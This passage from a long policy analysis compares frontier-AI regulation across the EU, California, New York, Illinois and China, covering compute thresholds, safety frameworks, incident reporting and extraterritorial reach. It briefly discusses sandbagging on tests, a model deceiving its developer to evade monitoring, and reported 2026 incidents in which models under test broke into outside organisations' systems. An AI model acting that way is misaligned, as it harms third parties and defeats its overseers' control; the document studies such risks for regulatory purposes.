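More recent figures for the higher threshold suggest similar growth. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ when Illinois passed its law in 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, a definition meant for the few most advanced models would cover many that are far behind the leaders.

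The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10²⁵ as an initial threshold for the most advanced models and noted that the models covered could change as the technology advanced and society adapted to it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold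 to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. On the April 2025 estimates, that increase would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to two.

The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A higher threshold would let the AI Office spend its time on the most capable models, but a model does not become less dangerous because a rival has released a better one. Raising the threshold makes sense only if defences have improved or the older models have proved safe.

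### How well compute predicts danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capabilities. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason before answering. It learned this through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

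Developers once used about 1% of their training compute after pre-training. By 2025, industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%. The state laws count this later compute, including reinforcement learning, toward a model's total. But if an operation of reinforcement learning improves a model more than an operation of pre-training, two models with the same total compute can have very different abilities.

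Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, is a bigger gap because it isn't part of training. The same model does better on many tasks when it uses more compute to answer. Customers can also run dozens of small models together, each working on part of a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

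A developer can also use a large model to teach a small one, which is called distillation. The small model may gain much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller one cost more than $5m. The amended definition has no such provision. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that the Commission has supported a different approach, which is to count the large model's compute towards the small model's total.

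As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers too many ordinary models and misses some capable ones. Cheaper chips push more ordinary models over the threshold, while better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If a new method halved the requirement, a model that used to take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 0.8 × 10²⁵ and drop below the EU's threshold despite being just as capable. A legislator could correct the first error by raising the threshold, but this would make the second one worse.

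How to count the compute used in training is also open to dispute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens when a model keeps learning after release, or when a covered model invents a more efficient way to train its successor. If states answer these questions differently, a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another, and developers could design their accounting to stay just under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting repeated and abandoned work, because leaving it out lets developers hide much of what they did.

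These problems are serious when classifying individual models but matter less when identifying the companies that build them. A developer with a model like o1-mini usually has larger models too, and the forecasts suggest that very large training runs will become more common. Compute probably identifies most leading developers, even if it misses some of their most capable products.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the American government to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead, and to update the definition as technology changes. That definition would be closer to what legislators care about, but it would give developers one more reason not to look for such capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and that learning to do so is one purpose of regulation.

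### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for their spending test would cover any developer that spent more than $1bn on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say legislators could choose a different amount.

They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each product. A bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer can likewise create risks that have little to do with any one model, for example by failing to vet its staff or letting a rival government steal its training methods.

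Their approach would also avoid arguments over whether an update is a new model. The developer would report regularly on all the models it was training, storing or using, and would report separately before any decision likely to increase the models' abilities or risks substantially.

Companies might try to escape coverage by dividing their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They say less about another difficulty with their sample test. Officials would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as AI research, so some disputes about how to count computing operations would become disputes about how to count spending.

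Small developers are the harder problem, because a $1bn test would miss a company that built a dangerous model for $50m. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, but they suggest strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. They still want special supervision of the richest developers, whose newest models would create risks nobody had seen before.

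They also consider a mixed approach, in which training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the whole company under supervision. The state laws already do this in part. They use compute to identify developers and revenue to decide how much to require of them, and some of their duties concern the company's security and internal conduct. Adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test would also cover well-funded laboratories with few customers, but not small developers with cheap, dangerous models.

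## What must a developer do before and after release?

On 1 February 2027, a hypothetical American developer sets aside enough chips to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It plans to launch the model in Europe on 1 September. Some of its deadlines come from the AI Act, which binds every provider, and others from the Code of Practice, which this developer has signed.

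### From the training plan to a year after launch

The developer can see from its plan that the model will cross the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission start immediately and end on 15 February. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, but the Commission learns of the model another way, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model itself. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

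The Code requires a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will assess and reduce its models' risks. The developer must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 15 March. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A developer that notifies late has less time, because the framework must also be final at least two weeks before launch.

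During training, the developer runs quick, mostly automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of computation or before more people get access. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Staff may already be using early versions for their own work. The European Commission says in its FAQ that its rules can cover a model used only in-house if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

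By 1 September the developer needs four things that the Act requires of general-purpose models, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, with the results, for the authorities to see on request;
- information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its limits and can meet their own duties;
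- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Because the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also have completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, as long as it sends a shorter interim version without delay.

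If the developer wants to give the model a new tool in November that would materially change what the model can do, it must redo the assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. Even without such a change, it must generally send the AI Office an updated report every six months while the model is among the developer's most capable models, so the first is due by 1 March 2028. It can skip an update in some cases, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a better model will replace it within a month. By 1 September 2028, the developer must have reviewed its framework and checked whether its staff followed it. It must keep the technical records for at least ten years after launch.

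### How signatories judge their own risks

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the provision on systemic-risk models, calls for evaluation with state-of-the-art methods, incident reports "without undue delay" and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Code is more specific about these requirements, and its chapter on the subject is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

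A developer that does not sign the code of practice must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Signing makes compliance easier to show but does not prove it. Articles 53 and 55 grant a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, although CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says signatories have that presumption.

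Every signatory must assess four risks for every covered model. The model might help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable large-scale cyberattacks. People might lose the ability to direct, change or shut it down. And someone might use it to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic elections, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

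The developer then tests the model. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the Code has rules on how thorough testing must be. For misuse risks, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario would be. They get a version with as few safeguards as possible and enough time to test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, using numbers or a label such as "moderate".

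To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets risk tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the current model's abilities. The developer says in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier.

For example, a developer's next cyber tier might begin when a model completes 60% of a set of simulated break-ins. The developer must leave a safety margin below that threshold for mistakes in its testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. If a new model completes 52%, but skilled attackers could plausibly raise the score by ten percentage points, the model is too close to the tier to count as clearly below it. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but does not set its size.

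The developer has promised that if it finds a risk unacceptable, it will not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again. This may mean delaying the launch, restricting who can use the model or withdrawing it from sale.

### Who else looks at the model

Under the Act, a developer can do all the testing itself. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that testing can be internal or independent and external, as long as it happens before the model first goes on the market. The Code is stricter and requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially, and to give those evaluators the same sort of access and time as their own testers.

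A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as an earlier one and scores at most slightly higher on relevant tests. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to launch. The second exception is understandable while few people have the necessary skills, but it means that a shortage of evaluators doesn't delay a release.

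After launch, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. This access might matter more than the evaluation before launch, because researchers who publish have less reason to please the company than evaluators who hope it will hire them again.

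The Model Report that the AI Office receives contains the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the developer would no longer consider the model safe enough. It also describes how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

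The Code's security rules protect a model's weights until the developer publishes or deletes them. At a minimum, the developer must plan for insiders and for a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not include a hostile government's intelligence service, but the developer must also consider any other attackers it expects. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, because stealing it would add little danger.

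### When something goes wrong

On 3 November the imaginary developer discovers that an intruder has copied the new model's weights. It must send the AI Office an initial report within five days, by 8 November. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it has only a well-founded suspicion that the model caused the incident.

The five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline for a death may be longer than for a cyberattack because an attack on a power grid, for example, could still be spreading when officials read the report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until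 it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes the Code for not making clear which incidents developers must report. The reporting deadlines are precise, but developers have some discretion over whether a breach was "serious" enough for a deadline to apply.

### California's published promises

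California's SB 53 relies more on public scrutiny. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to use a model extensively in-house (text in AGORA). The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

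Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model no later than its release. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. A company that already publishes a system card, the document that usually accompanies a major model, can include all of this information there.

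Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

The law covers a narrower range of harm than the Code and does not include mass manipulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve expert-level help with weapons, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without real human oversight, or a model escaping control.

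In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If somebody's life is in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what Europe covers. The theft on 3 November would be reportable in California only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 would probably not have qualified either, unless a model had also deceived its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California will therefore learn little about near-disasters, the incidents regulators could learn from with the least harm.

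SB 53 protects whistleblowers more strongly than the Code does. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and employees who sue successfully can recover their legal fees. The Code mentions not retaliating only as one example of a healthy company culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter acknowledged that EU law left gaps in whistleblower protection, and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

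Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making misleading statements or breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

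### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act resembles SB 53 after its March 2026 amendment, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers send the reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office can also write more detailed rules without going back to the legislature.

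Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer must file a statement with the department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that developers share the cost of running this system. According to IRMI, the attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators left out audits and whistleblower protection and reduced the fines they had first proposed.

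Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. California's legislators removed a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 before passing the bill. The Illinois auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over unredacted versions of its published documents, and a summary and redacted audit report then become public.

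Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls, whereas DLA Piper (2026) quotes the bill as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Under either description, the auditor checks the company's conduct and does not have to retest the model.

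Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit rules in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

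### Clearance before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly all general chatbots. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices examine a service before it opens to the public, though the measures call this a filing. Baidu, for instance, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone in August 2023 only after receiving clearance.

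China's examination mostly concerns what the service might say. Guidance from a Chinese standards committee in February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90% on a sample of the answers. It was meant to prevent content such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. The Chinese government has more power to stop a launch than the EU or the American states do, but it uses that power largely to control content, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass.

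The table compares the main duties.

| Regime | Duty | Timing | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU Code | Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | AI Office | No separate fine; the Act's fines apply if the developer breaches the Act |
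| EU Code | Report serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | As above |
| California | Safety framework and transparency reports | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release | Public | Up to $1m per violation for large developers |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
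| California | Report critical incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority | As above |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Department of Financial Services | Civil fines, sought by the attorney general |
| New York | Report critical incidents | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | As above |
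| Illinois | Report critical incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency agency and attorney general | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| Illinois | Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor; then state officials and the public | As above |
| China | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch, in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, orders to correct or suspension of the service |

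Only China requires developers to get clearance before release. In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough, documents the decision and launches. New York's disclosure statement does not need approval. Of these, the EU comes closest to prior approval, because the AI Office receives a detailed safety case by launch, but the imaginary developer's customers could be using its model for three weeks before the office received the full version.

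### Should developers set their own thresholds?

In Europe and the American states, developers largely choose the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. If two companies' models each completed 45% of the same simulated break-ins, a company that had set its threshold at 30% would have to add safeguards, while one that had set it at 60% could launch as planned. Both might comply with SB 53, which requires thresholds but does not say how high they may be.

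Critics can argue that this lets a company write its own safety standards, judge whether it has met them, and weaken them when an important product is about to fail. A Californian developer could relax its framework, release the model the next day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The penalties might also encourage weak commitments, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has good reason to keep it vague and undemanding. Competition makes this worse, because the most cautious company takes on burdens that its rivals avoid.

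Defenders of self-set thresholds can reply that nobody yet knows the right numbers. A test that separates safe from dangerous models this year may be too easy for all models next year, and developers could train their models to do well on any test written into law. Legislation is also slow. The EU had still not changed its compute threshold when enforcement began. A developer will often be the first to discover a new danger, and it can revise its own threshold within weeks.

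The Code also requires signatories to make their tiers measurable, justify them to the AI Office, and use methods that are at least state of the art, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. So if one company finds a better way to test for bioweapons risks, the others should have to catch up. The drafting chairs wanted the Code itself to be reviewed perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

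Defenders of letting developers set their own thresholds are right that thresholds need to change quickly, but that alone doesn't justify giving developers the final decision. The AI Office receives frameworks from several companies and can ask why one tolerates twice the risk that another does. In California, journalists and researchers can make the same comparison using the published frameworks, though they see less of the evidence and cannot demand an answer.

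Audits offer limited help with this problem. As Cooley (2026) notes, the Illinois law is a significant change from companies reporting on their own compliance, but an auditor who checks whether a developer kept its promises can pass one that promised very little. Legislators could fix that by setting a minimum for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, and letting developers choose only stricter thresholds. Someone in government would then have to choose that minimum and keep it up to date.

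## How can a law bind a developer in another country?

The AI Office can supervise companies in San Francisco because international law lets a government make rules for conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection with that conduct. A French hygiene inspector has no power over a restaurant in Chicago, even if half its customers are French tourists, because France lacks a sufficient connection with how it is run.

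*A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from the Transnational Litigation Blog (TLB), lists six traditional grounds on which a country can regulate conduct. Three matter most for AI. A government can regulate whatever people do on its territory, including what they sell there. It can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so the United States could make rules for OpenAI's work in any country. It can also regulate foreigners whose conduct abroad has substantial effects at home. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020) traces this "effects principle" to an American antitrust judgment of 1945. European governments used to protest when American courts relied on it, but the EU has since used it in competition cases against companies such as Apple and Google. Countries still disagree about exactly what it allows.

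A government's power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. In 1927 an international court considered whether Turkey could try a French sailor over a collision on the high seas that had killed Turkish nationals. The court held that countries have wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another country's territory without permission. Kamminga considers that discretion too wide, since in practice governments need a real connection with the event, but nobody disputes the limit on acting in another country's territory. The European Commission can therefore write rules for a developer in California, but it cannot search the developer's offices there unless the United States agrees.

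### Duties that start with a sale

In a 2014 article, *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law*, the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguished two kinds of law that people often confuse. An extraterritorial law, in her sense, binds people who have no relevant connection with the territory of the government that made it. A law that uses "territorial extension" applies only because of a local connection, such as a sale, but officials look at what the company did abroad to decide whether it has complied.

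EU transport rules show how far a law can reach abroad. The EU's 2008 rules on aviation emissions covered every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, and counted emissions from the whole journey. An airline flying from Los Angeles to Frankfurt had to account for fuel it burned over Nevada. American aviation companies challenged the rules, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld them because the aircraft landed in Europe. In 2015 the court similarly ruled that when live animals are transported from the EU, European welfare rules apply until the journey ends, even outside the EU.

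The court has not always gone so far. In 2019 it ruled that EU privacy law does not always require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide, though it let member states order this in individual cases. TLB's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* nevertheless finds the court surprisingly permissive. When the judges check a law against international custom, they intervene only if the legislators made an obvious mistake. An American developer would probably have little success arguing that the AI Act as a whole reaches too far.

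Scott's distinction makes some difference to the company that has to comply, because a law that requires a local connection leaves it the option of staying out of the market, while a law that applied to everyone in the world would not. Critics can still fairly question how much this matters. *Whither Territoriality* (2014) argues that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it sets conditions for foreign goods and services.

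### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act relies mainly on territorial extension. The current text of *Article 2 Scope* applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by Stan, said that the EU regulator can reach a laboratory even if it has a US address. Once the developer sells in Europe, the AI Office can ask how it tested the model in San Francisco and who could have copied the weights from a data centre in Texas.

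Article 2 reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that contain models, because it covers foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose a recruitment agency in Toronto runs a CV-sorting program on its own computers and emails the ranking to an employer in Madrid. The Act can apply to the agency even though the software never left Canada. Without this clause, a European employer could avoid the rules by sending the work abroad.

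The output clause does not mention models, however. If an American laboratory used an unreleased model to write a report for a client in Brussels, the clause could cover the system that produced the report. But the duties to manage systemic risk belong to providers of models, so the output clause, though the widest in Article 2, adds little to the EU's power over frontier developers.

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing a model on the EU market, so that the AI Office has someone to deal with in Europe. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source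 models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

Having a representative in the EU partly makes up for the Commission's inability to act on American soil, because officials can get documents from a company in Dublin. But the representative only knows what the developer tells it, and the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the developer, not the representative. If the developer stopped cooperating, the representative would resign and the AI Office would be left with old documents.

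### Copyright in training done elsewhere

The Act's copyright rules are a contentious example of territorial extension. Providers must have a policy for honouring rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. The stated reason is that a developer could otherwise gain an unfair advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

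Copyright is territorial, however. If an American developer copies a Danish novel onto servers in Virginia, American law, not Danish law, determines whether that is allowed. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but in 2025 it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Critics of recital 106 argue that it would give the Danish novelist control over copying in Virginia that no copyright law grants.

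The EU's defenders can reply that the Act does not change copyright law in Virginia. The novelist cannot sue there under European law, and the copying does not become illegal. The AI Office can penalise a company only if it wants to sell in Europe and has no adequate policy. The same reasoning allowed the EU to count emissions over Nevada.

That reply is stronger as an argument about international law than as a reading of the Act. The aviation rules expressly covered the whole flight. Article 53 of the AI Act, the binding provision, only requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and a developer could argue that its policy already complies because Union law does not govern copying in Virginia. The EU's courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the article does not contain.

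Ordinary copyright law might reach some foreign training. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics from their training data. If higher courts agree, a developer who brings such a model to Europe would also be bringing in the copies, so where the model was trained would matter less.

### Three American models that reach Europe

The easiest case is an American company that lets European businesses use its model through an API, an interface that connects their software to the model on the company's servers. The weights may never leave the United States, but offering the API in Europe places the model on the market there. The company therefore needs a representative, and the systemic-risk duties apply if the model is large enough.

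Suppose instead that the American company has no European customers and licenses its model to a software firm in Canada, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model has reached the EU market, and the American developer is normally its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If the Canadian firm sells the program in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

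This ensures that someone is answerable for a model that reaches Europe, but the substitute may not be able to do much. The Canadian firm did not train the model and may not know what data went into it. It would have to get that information from a developer that chose to stay out of Europe, test the model itself as well as it could, or withdraw the program.

The third developer publishes its weights on a public website under a licence that forbids use in the EU, as some licences now do. Free distribution does not by itself exempt the developer, because a company can place a model on the market without charging for it. Wernick and Meding (2026) note in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that even offering a download could in principle make the Act apply. The Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but they find that phrase unclear.

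The licence probably protects the developer, since the guidelines let developers exclude the EU. The exclusion would be less convincing if the developer advertised the model to Europeans or helped them install it. A business in Berlin that ignored the licence and built the model into its own product would have to meet the provider's duties itself.

The exclusion makes sense if the Act sets conditions for trade, because a company that declines to trade should not have to meet them. It makes much less sense if the Act is meant to protect Europeans from dangerous models, because a criminal in Lyon can download the weights as easily as if the licence allowed European use.

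### A model that stays inside an American laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco trains a model well above the EU's threshold and gives it only to its own staff, who use it to design the next model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. A company might never release a model that gives it an advantage over its rivals.

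On the simplest reading, the Act does not apply. Nobody has placed the model on the EU market, so the laboratory is not yet its provider. Two exclusions in Article 2 support this reading, though they cover different activities.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Wernick and Meding consider this exclusion very narrow, because a model that also serves product development does not meet the "sole purpose" test. A university team studying how models represent grammar might qualify, but a company that uses its model to build its next commercial product would have difficulty qualifying.

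Article 2(8) is more useful to companies because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Wernick and Meding read it as giving commercial developers relative freedom to experiment, provided the product complies when they sell it. They point out that companies still have to plan for compliance during development, since they would struggle to reconstruct years of documentation at launch.

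However, a laboratory's internal use of a model is not always research. Staff who use it to check contracts or answer job applicants are using it much as a customer would. A model that writes the training code for its successor is harder to classify. The successor is clearly under development, but the older model is already doing a job, so its own development phase is arguably over.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out several ways the Act might cover internal use, including through its rules on AI systems. A company can put a system "into service" by supplying it for its own use, and the Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems. If the laboratory's engineers in Dublin used the unreleased model through an in-house coding tool, the tool might therefore be covered. This wouldn't by itself trigger the systemic-risk duties, and the laboratory could avoid coverage by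 ending the Dublin office's access.

The Act could also apply because the European Commission considers some internal uses of a model to be placing it on the market. If the laboratory used the model to filter the messages Europeans send to its public chatbot, the model would be essential to a service for others, and the Act would probably apply. It is less clear whether a model that helped design the chatbot two years earlier would also be essential. If "essential" is read broadly, almost any model a commercial developer uses would count, and Article 2(8) would protect very little.

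The systemic-risk rules also suggest that duties begin before release. Providers must assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the preamble expects them to take measures throughout the model's life. They must notify the Commission at a point when the model may still be only a plan. The Code of Practice lists among the sources of systemic risk the ability to automate AI research, which a laboratory is most likely to use before release. These duties would make little sense if the law could never apply to what a developer does before release.

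The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if they apply at different times. Article 2(8) lets the developer experiment without complying with each product rule during development. When it brings the model to Europe, it must show that it managed the risks that arose during that period, and the AI Office can hold earlier failures against it. This reading gives both sets of provisions an effect and is consistent with the Act's emphasis on sale.

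The duty to notify the Commission does not cover a model that its developer has no plans to sell in Europe. Two laboratories could have identical models that can break into computer networks and that thieves would want to steal. If one laboratory plans to sell its model in Europe next spring, it has to notify the Commission. If the other plans to keep its model in-house, it owes the Commission nothing, although it could change its mind within a month. Until the first model launches, both pose the same danger to Europeans.

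International law would probably allow the EU to close this gap. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to foreign conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Article 2 contains no similar test, but legislators could add one for models that are likely to harm Europeans.

### The incidents of July 2026

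In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, legislators never foresaw such escapes, and it would be a stretch to say a company puts an AI agent into service when the agent escapes during a test. The Act's definition of placing on the market requires supply, and the companies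 had supplied nothing to anybody.

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

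The comparison is a good argument for a law on escaped models, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them. The official's reasoning resembles the effects principle, but Article 2 covers a model only if a provider places it on the market. A company that lets a virus escape may well owe its victims compensation under other laws, even if it sold them nothing.

The exception for real-world tests also leaves the matter unsettled. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on a real company takes place outside a simulation. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which the developer runs outside a laboratory to collect reliable data and check that the system complies. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition well. The Commission could answer that the exclusion should depend on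 where the test took place, since otherwise a developer would benefit from having isolated its model carelessly.

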